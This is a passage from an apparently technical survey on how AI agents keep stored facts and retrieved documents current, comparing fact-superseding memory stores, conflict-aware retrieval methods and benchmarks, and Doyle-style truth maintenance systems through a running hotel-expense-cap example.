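Qin and Lu found the same problem with real conversational phrasing. On 78 questions about changed facts, a store filled by a small model gave 53% accuracy and a 33% rate of outdated answers, because the model missed changes that people mentioned in passing. A larger model caught more of them and improved the figures to 62% and 20%, but it stored 20,141 facts under 18,050 keys, so few facts had an earlier version to close. Searching the original conversation and dropping turns that the software had marked as replaced gave 65% and 11%. Settling the current value at storage time therefore worked better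 when changes were stated neatly, but worse when people mentioned them in passing.

A company has an advantage here because it can draw up the list of keys itself. It has a limited number of caps, deadlines and approval thresholds, and the departments that set them know what other documents call them.

### Letting a model decide what to close

Other systems use a language model to spot replacements, so they don't depend on exact keys. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes Graphiti, the engine behind a memory product sold by Zep AI. Graphiti stores facts as links between named things, such as a company and its travel cap. Each link has four timestamps: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the software created the link, and when it retired the link. The software also converts relative dates such as "two weeks ago" to calendar dates, based on when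 the message was sent.

When a new fact arrives, a model checks it against related links for contradictions. If contradictory facts have overlapping valid times, Graphiti sets the old fact's end to the new fact's start. Policy A would therefore run until 1 March, provided the model extracted the effective date from Policy B. When Graphiti must choose between two facts, however, it gives priority to the one added to the store more recently.

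In Murshed's test on 150 facts, Graphiti correctly retired 157 of 179 replaced statements, but its default search ignored those retirements. The search put the current statement first for only 35% of questions, worse than plain similarity search. Ranking valid links first raised this to 83%. A company that buys such a system should check that its search uses the dates it stores.

Graphiti also has trouble undoing mistakes. Qin and Lu gave several systems a wrong update and later told them it was wrong, without repeating the original value. Whenever their own system had stored the wrong update, it restored the original value. Graphiti never did, because it kept the old fact but had no operation to make it current again.

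*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) presents ERASE, a method that edits the store each time a document arrives. ERASE retrieves the stored facts most similar to the document, and a model decides whether the document supports each one, leaves it unchanged or makes it false. The model then tries to rewrite the false ones as true statements, and ERASE adds the new document's facts. For example, after news of Queen Elizabeth's death, ERASE can change the entry on Scotland's head of state to King Charles.

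ERASE was 6 to 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval at answering questions about news articles and simple conversations. It gave no clear gain when a change had indirect effects, such as a new job that also changes someone's colleagues. Rewriting an entry also removes the old version and its history, so an agent could lose the €150 cap while February claims were still coming in.

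The results depend a good deal on the quality of the model. When Murshed rebuilt ERASE with a capable model, it put the current statement first for 95% of questions. With a weaker model, ERASE also deleted facts that the new statement didn't mention, and for 13% of facts no version remained in the search results.

*MEMOIR* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which considers replacing an older item only if a newer one is very similar and a word-based check finds a sign of conflict between them. It then asks a model whether the newer item replaces the older one, using three differently worded prompts. If at least two of the answers are yes, the system keeps the older item but marks it as retired. The similarity threshold of 0.85 may be too strict, since Yadav's contradictory pairs averaged 0.81, although scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable.

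### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Many agents have no table of facts and instead rewrite a set of notes as they go. Patel (2026) tested this in *Supersede* with 78 questions about facts that changed during a conversation. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole conversation, and 77% when it had to rely on notes of at most 300 characters. The notes had often dropped the relevant fact or still held the old value.

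On 25 of the questions, a smaller model's score fell from 68% to 28% when the conversation grew from about two sessions to 48. Allowing proportionally longer notes, of about 7,150 characters, left the score at 28%. The added sessions were irrelevant chatter, so the experiment measured the effect of clutter, not of more frequent changes. The sample of 25 questions is also small.

Patel trained a model with three billion parameters on invented conversations, rewarding it for giving the current value. On the real conversations, its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78. That is one training run and a low score, but it suggests that a model can learn to keep its notes current.

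Patel also found that leading models correctly answered every question about simple, templated updates when they had the full history. Those updates used explicit wording such as "now", which Yadav's sentences left out. Even so, ordinary retrieval probably scored low on Yadav's templates more because the order of events was missing than because the updates were difficult.

### The hotel cap under the rule

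Suppose the company applies the simplest version of the rule, with "hotel cap" as the key and the order of arrival as the clock:

| Arrival | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss notice, June 2025 | Closes €150, opens €220 | The Swiss cap applies everywhere |
| Policy B, 10 February 2026 | Closes €220, opens €180 | The new cap applies at once, including in Switzerland |
| FAQ, April 2026 | Closes €180, opens €150 | The old cap returns |

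On 5 February the agent would have approved both bookings, since €170 is below €220. From April it would refuse €170 for current trips, although Policy B allows it. Giving Switzerland its own key would stop the Swiss notice from replacing the general cap. But the rule would still retire Policy A on 10 February, nineteen days early, so the agent would wrongly approve €170 for the night of 20 February.

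Using effective dates fixes the early closure. The software should end Policy A the day before Policy B takes effect, no matter when Policy B arrives, and it should choose the row that covers the night of the stay, not the row that is open today. MemStrata has columns for these dates, but Yadav used order of arrival in the tests and left questions about past dates for later work.

Dates can also keep the FAQ from closing a row, if a new statement may do so only when it takes effect later than the recorded one. Murshed tested this by having outdated reports arrive late. A store that always accepted the latest arrival dropped from 97% to 88% when this happened to a tenth of the facts, and to 49% when it happened to half. A store that compared dates stayed at 97%, but it also fell to 49% when Murshed shuffled the dates.

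The FAQ's figure dates from 2025, but its file may be dated April 2026 because somebody uploaded it or corrected a typo then. If the software uses the file's date, the FAQ looks newer than Policy B. Someone has to supply the date from which the rule itself applies, and the software shouldn't retire an existing fact based on a page without that date.

Adding the country to the key keeps the Swiss and general caps apart. The software then needs a rule that a specific row outranks a general one, so that a traveller to Zurich gets €220 and a traveller to Lyon gets €180. This assumes that Policy B leaves the Swiss notice in force, as it does in the example. If the finance department had meant Policy B to replace every earlier cap, the software would have left the Swiss row open because its key was different, and someone would have had to close it by hand.

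Software also has to be careful about showing closed rows to the model. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, compared storing past values as separate dated versions with storing them as a short sentence inside the current entry. On questions about a past value, the model got 72 of 81 right with dated versions and 79 with the sentence. Spencer attributes the gap to the old values reappearing in front of the model. It is only seven answers, but it favours having the software select the row for the night in question and pass on only that one.

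### Facts that don't fit a key

The rule assumes that each key has one value at a time, but many have more than one. A company can have several approved hotels, and adding one doesn't remove the others. Murshed could use only 892 of 5,839 facts for the main test, mostly because the rest had more than one value in some year. Spencer found a memory system that had filed a permanent allergy under a general "health state" key, where a record of a passing cold then replaced it.

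Records that accumulate cause similar trouble. When Qin and Lu dropped statements that seemed to have been replaced, for every type of question, accuracy on questions that required counting, such as how many films someone had watched, fell from 29% to 15%. The software treated each new film as an update to the last one. It could make the same mistake with a traveller's expense claims, treating each new claim as a correction of the last.

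Two current documents can also disagree without either replacing the other. If the finance department and the travel office set caps of €160 and €180 that take effect on the same day, the rule keeps whichever arrived last. Qin and Lu's system can instead mark a fact as contested and keep both values until someone decides between them. It flagged the conflict in all 140 tests. Graphiti kept both reports open in only 11% of cases.

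Much of a company's written knowledge has no single value to replace. A paragraph explaining when a manager may approve an exception, or a report on why a supplier failed, loses important conditions when reduced to a subject, a relation and an object. The bitemporal table suits caps, deadlines, prices and named responsibilities, and the rest has to stay as text.

The rule also doesn't cover the agent's own conclusions. "Booking 71 breaks the cap" has its own key, and no later policy supplies a new value for that key, so closing the €150 row leaves the conclusion open even though it depended on that row.

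## Letting the model weigh conflicting passages when it answers

To keep a table of current facts, someone has to decide in advance what counts as the same fact and what counts as a replacement. Some developers prefer to leave the documents as they are and let the language model deal with conflicts between them when an employee asks a question.

The best argument for waiting until a question arrives to resolve conflicts is that a difference between two documents often matters for some questions and not for others. The finance department's €160 cap and the travel office's €180 cap, for example, conflict only for claims between those amounts. The question can also determine which document applies. The answer to "What can I spend in Lyon next week?" depends on Policy B, and the answer to "Did booking 58 break the rules?" depends on Policy A. A capable model with all the documents and their dates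 could get both right. It could also use the conditions and exceptions that don't fit in a table.

Sorting facts before anyone asks a question can discard correct information. Cattan and colleagues searched the web for "When did Toyota first come?" and found snippets giving the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a first car. Software that filed all three under one key would have retired two correct dates.

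### Early studies

Researchers first looked at conflicts between a passage and what the model had learned in training. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to 2021, when Shayne Longpre and co-authors found that models often answered from their training rather than the passage. In 2022 Hung-Ting Chen, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found that models followed the retrieved text instead of their training.

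Many of the early tests swapped one name for another in a passage, which made the conflicts easy to construct but unlike most real ones. *WikiContradict* (2024) instead tested disagreements between passages, using 253 contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. Models of the time often failed to identify or handle them. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers kept the idea that different kinds of disagreement need different answers.

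### Naming the kind of conflict first

The simplest method is to have the model name the type of disagreement before it writes an answer. Cattan and colleagues tested this with the CONFLICTS benchmark. They searched Google for 458 questions and gave the results, about nine per question, to two annotators, who independently labelled the type of disagreement among the results, then reconciled their labels. A third annotator reviewed the labels. For each type of disagreement, the researchers defined what a good answer looks like.

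The percentages below show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, gave that kind of answer. With the plain prompt, the model received only the question and the search results. In the next column, it first classified the disagreement, then wrote the answer in a separate step. In the last column, the researchers gave it the annotators' label for the disagreement.

| Type | Questions | Wanted answer | Plain prompt | Model names the type | Correct type given |
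|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A clear answer without alternatives | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | The partial answers combined, not presented as a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | A neutral summary of each side | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information, or misinformation | 62 and 5 | The current or correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

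Cattan and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. Across all six set-ups, having the model name the type of conflict before answering raised the share of suitable answers by 9 percentage points on average, and giving it the correct type raised the share by 24. Much of the difference probably comes from models misidentifying the type, since even the best model identified it correctly for only 65.3% of questions.

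For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the gain came almost entirely from questions on which sources hold different opinions. With a plain prompt, the model often gave one side of the argument, or both sides with a strong tilt. For outdated information and misinformation, the gain was about one question. The model had usually found the right answer already, but often hedged by adding other figures. So this kind of prompt would help an agent that reports on whether unlimited holiday works, but would do much less for one that looks up a hotel cap.

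The benchmark also treats the most recent information as the right answer to an outdated-information conflict. That suits a question about how many people have visited the International Space Station, but in the hotel example it would produce €180 for the night of 20 February. A company's prompt should tell the model to apply the rule in force on the date the question is about.

### Detecting, classifying and resolving in stages

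ConflictRAG, a system by Wang and colleagues, works in separate steps. It retrieves five passages, which make ten pairs to check for conflicts. Asking a language model about every pair would be slow, so the software first converts each passage, together with the question, into a vector. A small classifier then compares the two vectors in each pair and estimates whether the passages conflict and, if so, whether they disagree on facts, dates or opinions. The software sends a pair to a language model only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7.

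The classifier handles 73% of pairs without that help. This cuts the cost from 6.8 to 2.6 cents per question, but accuracy at spotting conflicts falls from 95.1% to 90.8%.

Each type of conflict then has its own rule. For opinions, the model presents every view with its source. For dates, the software ranks the passages by recency, and the model follows the latest and mentions the change. For facts, a language model scores each passage from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the other passages. The software calculates the weight of each criterion from the scores themselves. If x_ij is the score of passage i on criterion j, and there are m passages, then:

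p_ij = x_ij / Σ_i x_ij

E_j = −(1 / ln m) Σ_i p_ij ln p_ij

w_j = (1 − E_j) / Σ_k (1 − E_k)

When every passage has the same score on a criterion, E_j equals 1 and the criterion gets no weight, because it can't help choose between the passages. Finally, the software measures each passage's distance from an ideal passage, with the best score on every criterion, and from a worst passage, with the worst. It gives the highest rank to the passage that is closest to the ideal relative to its distance from the worst.

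Suppose Policy B scores 0.9 on both authority and recency, while the FAQ scores 0.3 on authority and 1.0 on recency because its file dates from April 2026. The two tie on everything else. Authority then receives about 99% of the weight, and Policy B wins. But if the classifier labels the pair as a conflict of dates, the rule is to follow the latest passage, so a system that relies on the file's date would choose the FAQ and answer €150.

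So the result can depend on the label. The classifier correctly labeled 74.3% of pairs in a test set with inserted conflicts and 65.7% in AmbigQA, a collection of naturally ambiguous questions.

On the set with inserted conflicts, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, ConflictRAG answered 71.4% of questions correctly, compared with 53.4% for ordinary retrieval. A single prompt that asked the model to find, classify and resolve the conflict reached 65.3%. Wang and colleagues estimate that the grading model's bias toward structured answers explains up to 2.5 points of their lead, which leaves an advantage of three or four points over the single prompt. Some companies would consider that worth the extra components, but most of the gain over ordinary retrieval seems to come from making the model look for conflicts.

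### Comparing facts in a graph

A disputed fact can be hard to pick out from several long passages. In *TruthfulRAG*, Liu, Shang and Zhang therefore use a language model to break the retrieved text into triples of the kind MemStrata stores, which software joins into a graph. The software finds the items in the graph that best match the question, follows links up to two steps away, and keeps the paths that contain the most matching items.

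The software then tests each path against the model's own knowledge. The model answers the question once without any retrieved text and once with each path, and the software calculates the entropy of each answer. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words and low when one word dominates. The change caused by path p is:

ΔH_p = H(answer | question, p) − H(answer | question)

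A large rise suggests that the path contradicts something the model learned in training. The software keeps only the paths whose rise exceeds a threshold, and the model writes its final answer from them. Across four sets of questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 78.8% accuracy this way, compared with 68.6% with ordinary retrieval and 76.5% with the strongest competing method. The method also improved on ordinary retrieval with Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, but with those models it beat the strongest competing method by less than a percentage point.

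The method assumes that the retrieved text is right and the model's training is out of date. If the store contains an old medical memo and the model has learned the newer guideline, the filter will select the memo because it conflicts with what the model learned. The method also compares each path only with the model, not with other paths, so it can't choose between €150 and €180, about which the model learned nothing in training.

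Ye and colleagues deal with the same kind of conflict by training two encoders, one to recognise what a statement is about and the other to recognise whether two statements agree on the facts. This separation addresses a weakness of ordinary embedding similarity, which barely distinguishes port 8000 from port 8080. The software passes both scores to the model along with the question, plus an estimate of whether the model could answer unaided. In a test on statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting alone. (F1 combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of alarms that were correct.)

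### Debate between copies of a model

When a model reads all the passages at once, it can choose the figure that appears more often. In the hotel example, €150 appears in two documents and €180 in one. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, try to prevent this with MADAM-RAG, a method that gives each document to a separate copy of the model.

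Each copy first answers from its own document. Another copy, the aggregator, combines the answers into one, with an explanation. The first copies then read this summary and keep or revise their answers. The debate stops after three rounds, or sooner if no copy changes its answer. For instance, if asked when Michael Jordan was born, the copies might answer 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and 1998 from a document that the researchers had falsified. A good final answer includes the first two years and leaves out the third.

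The method helped most against false information. On FaithEval, a test with subtly altered passages, Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.1% with debate and 27.3% when one prompt held all the documents. On the paper's own benchmark of 500 questions, which mixes ambiguous names with false and irrelevant documents, the scores were 34.4% and 32.6%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 28% and 25%. The scoring is strict, since an answer has to include every correct option and no false one, but a gain of two or three points is small for so many extra calls to the model.

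When each copy of the model reads only one document, it may also lack context it needs to understand that document. In *X-MADAM-RAG*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) built a related system for Chinese and English documents that disagree. It scored 96.7% when the documents used set phrases such as "the answer is", but 30% after the researchers rewrote them in more natural prose. A single prompt containing all the rewritten documents scored 65%. The system's weak point was extracting an answer from each document, since the later steps worked perfectly when given the correct extractions. The researchers tested only one model, with seven billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. Still, a company's policies look more like the rewritten documents than the ones with set phrases.

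### How well models find the conflict

Every method above depends on noticing the disagreement. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) tested that step alone, with 1,080 pairs of short texts. The researchers took connected facts from Wikidata, used a model to alter some of them, and turned the original and altered versions into prose. Some conflicts are direct, such as one text placing a nature reserve in a county and the other denying it. Others take several steps to see, such as one text putting a district inside Moscow and the other putting it inside a neighbouring town.

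Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4o-mini did best, detecting a conflict in 83.6% of pairs but locating every conflicting sentence in only 55%. People detected 92.5% and located 83.3%, although only three annotators took part, with 20 examples each. OpenAI's o1 located a single direct conflict more often than GPT-4o-mini (86.5% against 78.9%) but did far worse when the conflict took several steps to work out (30.7% against 54.7%).

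The detection scores probably overstate how well models detect conflicts. Every pair in MAGIC contains at least one conflict, and a model gets credit if it notices one in any of three attempts, so a model that always reported a conflict would score 100%. MAGIC doesn't measure false alarms, which also matter for an agent answering hundreds of questions a day.

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfRAG, a benchmark of 1,814 real questions, each with an average of 9.58 paragraphs retrieved from the web. For 57.2% of the questions, the paragraphs explicitly contradict each other. A model has to group the competing answers, cover all of them, and give the reasons behind each. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both fell well short. The web is a harsher setting than most company stores, where fewer authors write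 about the same thing, so the 57.2% isn't a guide to how often an internal agent will meet contradictions.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from China Mobile, is the closest test to a company's situation. Its questions come from the logs of working retrieval systems in fields such as energy, law and finance. In 309 cases the retrieved passages contradicted each other, partly because the researchers had added conflicts, which were rare in the logs. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the conflict most often, in 44.3% of cases, compared with 42.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.5% for GPT-4.1.

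These rates are far below the 90.8% accuracy of ConflictRAG's detector, and the difference in task probably explains much of the gap. The detector only had to judge whether two passages conflict, whereas in EnterpriseRAG the model had to answer a question, follow a list of formatting rules and mention the conflict. About a third of the prompts included instructions on how to treat the retrieved evidence, such as citing both sources when they disagree, and all 13 models recognised more conflicts in those cases. Miao and colleagues didn't assign the instructions at random, so the cases may differ in other ways, but adding such a line to a company's prompt takes almost no effort.

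Ye and colleagues give a formula that shows how much missed conflicts matter. In a simplified case, where a model that gets a warning makes no more errors than usual, the extra error rate is:

extra errors = ρ α (ζ − ε)

Here ρ is the share of questions that bring back misleading passages, and α is the share of those that the system fails to flag. ε is the usual error rate, and ζ is the error rate when misleading passages go unflagged. Suppose a tenth of questions bring back misleading passages, the system misses 56% of them, and each miss raises the chance of an error by 50 percentage points. The agent then gives 2.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions. A company can reduce ρ by cleaning up the store or α by improving detection.

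### Results for newer models

Most of these scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer models on 5,781 examples. On conflicts over time, GPT-5 answered 68% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.9%. No model scored above 45% on conflicts that require several steps of reasoning.

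For models released in 2026, the evidence comes from related tasks. *KC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on interactive tasks that contain conflicting evidence. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 79.7% of the personal-assistant tasks but only 7% of those in a domain labelled "Region". DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 had similarly uneven results. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a company's own documents.

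*CLASHarness* (2026) tests conflicts between agents that operate a computer. Claude Opus 5 passed 23.5% of its tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.8% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 20.5%. Operating software is difficult in itself, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the conflicts.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) is more informative about where newer models fail. It tests Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on personal memories that really do conflict. All five were better at recognising a conflict than at acting sensibly on it. They often described the disagreement but neither asked the question that would have settled it nor chose a step they could later undo. In the expenses example, an agent failing this way would note that two caps apply to a €170 claim and then reject the claim anyway.

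### The same work for every question

An agent that weighs conflicting passages at answer time repeats the work for every question. The direct cost can be modest. At ConflictRAG's 2.6 cents per question, a thousand questions a day cost about $9,500 a year. But the number of pairs of passages to compare grows quickly, from 10 for five passages to 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. MADAM-RAG needs up to 18 model calls to answer one question with five documents and three full rounds.

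Weighing the passages again for each question also means that a correction doesn't last. If a finance officer tells the agent on Monday that the FAQ is wrong, but nobody changes the store or saves the correction, the agent will retrieve the FAQ again on Tuesday and may reach the same wrong answer. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that warns about conflicts among the passages it is about to use, but also checks documents when they are uploaded and asks the user to resolve any contradictions at that point.

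### Passages the search leaves out

A model can compare only the passages it receives. If the search returns Policy A and the FAQ but not Policy B, both passages say €150 and the agent sees no conflict. Better reasoning won't fix this, and the agreement may make the wrong answer look well supported.

One remedy is to let the agent search again. In an example from *Context as an Environment* (2026), a user asks whether Pamela ever helped with vendors or saved setup time at events. The agent searches for evidence that she did, then for evidence that she didn't. It finds the user's correction of the earlier claim and checks that nothing later reversed that correction. For the hotel cap, the agent would similarly run a second search for any later rule on the same subject. Answering the Pamela question took ten steps, about 104,000 input tokens and 133 seconds. That much searching is acceptable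 for a disputed contract, but slow for an employee about to book a room.

Longer passages help as well. Cattan and colleagues found that Google's short snippets often left out the context needed to resolve a conflict, so they used 512-token sections of the full pages. Attaching a document's title, scope and effective date to every chunk would supply some of that context.

### Different answers to the same question

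Two employees can also get different answers about the same rule if one asks about the "hotel cap" and the other about the "lodging allowance", the FAQ's term. Their searches return different passages, or the same passages in a different order, and the order can affect the answer. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each passage contributed to an answer by comparing how probable the answer was with and without that passage. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the total contribution. In stronger models, the contributions were more even but still far from equal.

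The effect of passage order varies with the model and the task. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two texts in each MAGIC pair, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 83.6% to 81.9%, while Mixtral's rose from 37.9% to 46.5%. Sorting passages by effective date before the model reads them can remove some of the variation, because small changes in similarity scores no longer change the order.

Some inconsistency will remain, because differently worded questions will still bring back different passages. That may be tolerable when employees ask for background on a supplier, but it is much harder to defend when the agent refuses one traveller's €170 claim and approves a colleague's for the same night. For decisions like these, it is safer to have software select the cap by date and country, and have the model handle only the parts of the claim that require interpretation, such as whether a conference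 justifies an exception.

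## Recording the reasons for each conclusion (truth maintenance systems)

Closing the €150 row in the table or removing Policy A from the index doesn't change the agent's note that booking 71 breaks the cap. When a document is retired, the agent also has to drop the conclusions it drew from it. Chae and colleagues found that an outdated conclusion can mislead an agent even when the corrected fact is beside it.

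A truth maintenance system stores, beside each conclusion, a list of what it depends on. When a source changes, software uses these lists to find and withdraw the conclusions that depended on it, and leaves the others alone. The model doesn't have to work out which old notes have lost their support.

### Doyle's system

*Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the idea to Jon Doyle's 1978 MIT master's thesis, published as a journal article the following year. Doyle separated two jobs that earlier programs had mixed together. The problem solver draws inferences, and the truth maintenance system records each one and works out which statements the program may currently accept. In an AI agent, the language model would be the problem solver, and ordinary software could do the record-keeping.

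The system gives each statement a node and labels it IN or OUT. IN means that the statement currently has a valid reason behind it, and OUT means that it has none. The reasons are justifications, which Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, writes as:

J = ⟨I | O → c⟩

Here c is the conclusion, I is the in-list and O is the out-list. The justification is valid when every node in I is IN and every node in O is OUT. A node may have several justifications, but one valid justification is enough to make it IN, as long as the chain of reasons behind it doesn't lead back to the node itself. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, and its conclusion is a premise.

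The out-list lets a program draw a conclusion that holds unless something else turns up. For instance, the agent can conclude that the cap for a given night is €150 unless a later policy covers that night.

A statement can be OUT without being false. Forbus and de Kleer (1993), in *Building Problem Solvers*, explain that a program can give a statement and its negation separate nodes, which allows four combinations of labels. If "booking 71 breaks the cap" is IN and "booking 71 is within the cap" is OUT, the agent should refuse the claim. If both are OUT, neither is supported, and the agent has to check again. If both are IN, it has a contradiction.

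### The two bookings as a network

On 5 February the agent found that bookings 58 and 71, at €170 a night each, break the cap. A careless design would give both conclusions the same reason, "Policy A is the current policy". When the company marks Policy A as no longer current on 1 March, that node goes OUT and so do both conclusions. The agent then loses its correct finding that booking 58, for the night of 20 February, broke the cap. If the expenses software pays any claim without a recorded violation, it will pay the €170.

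The relabelling worked correctly in this case, but the justification was wrong. The finding about booking 58 never depended on Policy A being current in March. It depended on the cap that governed the night of 20 February, so the justifications have to name the cap for each night:

| Conclusion | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| The cap for 20 February is €150 | Policy A set a €150 cap from January 2024 | A later policy covers 20 February |
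| The cap for 12 March is €150 | Policy A set a €150 cap from January 2024 | A later policy covers 12 March |
| Booking 58 breaks the cap | The cap for 20 February is €150; booking 58 costs €170 | (empty) |
| Booking 71 breaks the cap | The cap for 12 March is €150; booking 71 costs €170 | (empty) |

On 5 February both nodes in the out-lists are OUT, so all four conclusions are IN. On 10 February the agent reads Policy B and records that it applies from 1 March, which makes "a later policy covers 12 March" IN. The €150 cap for that night goes OUT, and so does the finding about booking 71. The first and third rows don't mention 12 March, so the finding about booking 58 doesn't change. The agent then records a €180 cap for 12 March, with Policy B as its reason, and concludes that booking 71 is within it.

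The software keeps the justifications of conclusions that have gone OUT, so it can restore those conclusions without any new reasoning. If the finance department withdrew Policy B as an error, the agent would retract its statement about that policy, and the €150 cap for 12 March and the finding about booking 71 would both come back.

The same records can explain a decision. If the traveller with booking 58 asks why the agent refused the claim, the software can trace the justifications backwards: the room cost €170, the cap for that night was €150, Policy A set that cap, and no later policy covers the night. But the labels show only what the agent believes now. An auditor who wants to know what it believed on 5 February needs a log of when each label changed (the recorded time described in the previous sections).

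### How relabelling works

In Beck's account of Doyle's procedure, the system stores each new justification and checks its conclusion. If the conclusion is already IN, or if the new justification isn't valid, no label changes. Otherwise the system marks as "unknown" that conclusion and every node whose current label depends on it, directly or through other nodes. It then labels each node whose label follows from nodes already settled. If some are still undecided, it makes provisional choices and backtracks when a choice undermines an earlier one.

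In the hotel example, three nodes become unknown when Policy B arrives: "a later policy covers 12 March", the €150 cap for that night, and the finding about booking 71. The system does not check booking 58.

Retracting a statement is harder, because conclusions can end up supporting each other. Suppose the agent wrote a travel guide from Policy A in January and an onboarding note from the guide in February. It later checked the guide against the note and recorded the note as a second reason for the guide. If the company then retracts the statement the guide was based on, a simple program would look for another reason for the guide, find that the note is still IN, and keep the guide. The note would also stay IN because it rests on the guide, so the €150 figure would survive with no support outside these two documents.

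Forbus and de Kleer avoid this by retracting in two phases. The system first marks as OUT everything whose current explanation includes the retracted statement, including the guide and the note. It looks for other reasons only after it has finished marking. The guide and the note now support only each other, so both stay OUT. A conclusion with an independent reason is restored in the second phase. For example, a claim might need a manager's signature because the room was too expensive and also because the traveller booked late. If the first reason is retracted, the second is enough to restore the requirement.

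An agent may reason wrongly from a correct source, for example by misreading a clause. Doyle gave no direct way to remove a justification. Beck shows that a program can get the same effect by adding an extra node to each justification's out-list, which it can use to turn the justification off. To turn it back on, the program has to add a new copy of the justification. Beck also gives a procedure that removes justifications entirely.

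### What relabelling costs

McAllester shows that the simpler kind of system, which labels statements for one set of assumptions at a time, needs at most linear time and space for each query, so doubling the number of recorded reasons at most roughly doubles the work. The system can usually do much less work, because when a few assumptions change it updates the previous labels instead of starting again.

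The linear bound covers systems without out-lists. With out-lists, statements can depend on one another's absence. If the agent uses the finance department's cap unless the travel office's applies, and the travel office's cap unless the finance department's applies, two labellings are equally good and the system settles on one. A statement that holds only if it doesn't hold has no acceptable labelling, and Beck shows that Doyle's procedure can then return a wrong answer or, in a slightly larger example, never finish. Beck cites a proof by Charles Elkan that deciding whether an acceptable labelling exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

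The hotel network has no loops of this kind, so each label follows from the ones before it. A company can keep it that way by banning loops, or it can drop out-lists altogether. Forbus and de Kleer find systems with out-lists "surprisingly hard to use", so they leave them out of their textbook's programs. In their preferred version, the agent would list "no later policy covers 12 March" as an ordinary assumption, and a program would retract it when Policy B arrived.

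Changing labels takes much less computation than replacing the withdrawn findings. If Policy A supports 10,000 stored findings with three reasons each, the software has to check about 30,000 links, which takes an ordinary computer a moment. Replacing the findings requires a model to read the documents and reason again for each one.

The agent can put that off by withdrawing conclusions at once and working out new ones only when asked. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) points to Adapton, a programming system that marks results as out of date when their inputs change and updates them on demand. In a report for the US Air Force, *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, Doyle (1994) similarly argued that a planner should revise part of a large plan only if the expected benefit justifies the effort. This is reasonable for plans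 but risky for expense claims if an outdated finding stays IN because nobody thinks it worth checking.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

Doyle's system also handles contradictions. Early AI programs often solved problems by trying one option after another, and when they hit a contradiction they usually undid the most recent choice, even if it had nothing to do with the contradiction. Suppose a program assumes A, then C, then E, and finds a contradiction that follows from A and C. Undoing E wastes time. With the reasons on record, the program can go straight back to C, the latest choice involved in the contradiction. Researchers call this dependency-directed backtracking.

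The records also save the program from repeating work. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, gives a toy problem with three two-way choices, each of which triggers a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations, and ordinary backtracking takes 14. Eight of the 14 repeat earlier ones, so a program that keeps its results needs only six.

Suppose the agent reads Policy B but fails to notice that it replaces Policy A for the night of 12 March. The caps of €150 and €180 are both IN for that night. If a programmer has declared that one night can't have two caps, the system registers a contradiction and follows the justifications back to its assumptions, which in Doyle's terms are nodes that are IN only because something else is OUT. It might find that the €150 cap depends on there being no record that a later policy covers the night, and that the €180 cap depends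 on there being no record that the traveller is exempt from Policy B.

The system then picks one assumption to reject and creates a justification for a node on its out-list. If it picks the first, it concludes that a later policy covers 12 March, which is correct. If it picks the second, it concludes that the traveller is exempt from Policy B, which nobody in the company ever wrote. The records narrow the search to two assumptions but don't show which one is wrong. Beck also notes that the justifications added this way can leave the system with beliefs that the original justifications don't support. An agent that decides expense claims should give a person the list of assumptions instead of choosing one itself.

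Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that the systems of this period worked in practice but had no systematic theory for judging whether their changes were rational. In the following decade, philosophers and logicians developed belief revision theory, an attempt at such a theory.

### Holding several pictures at once

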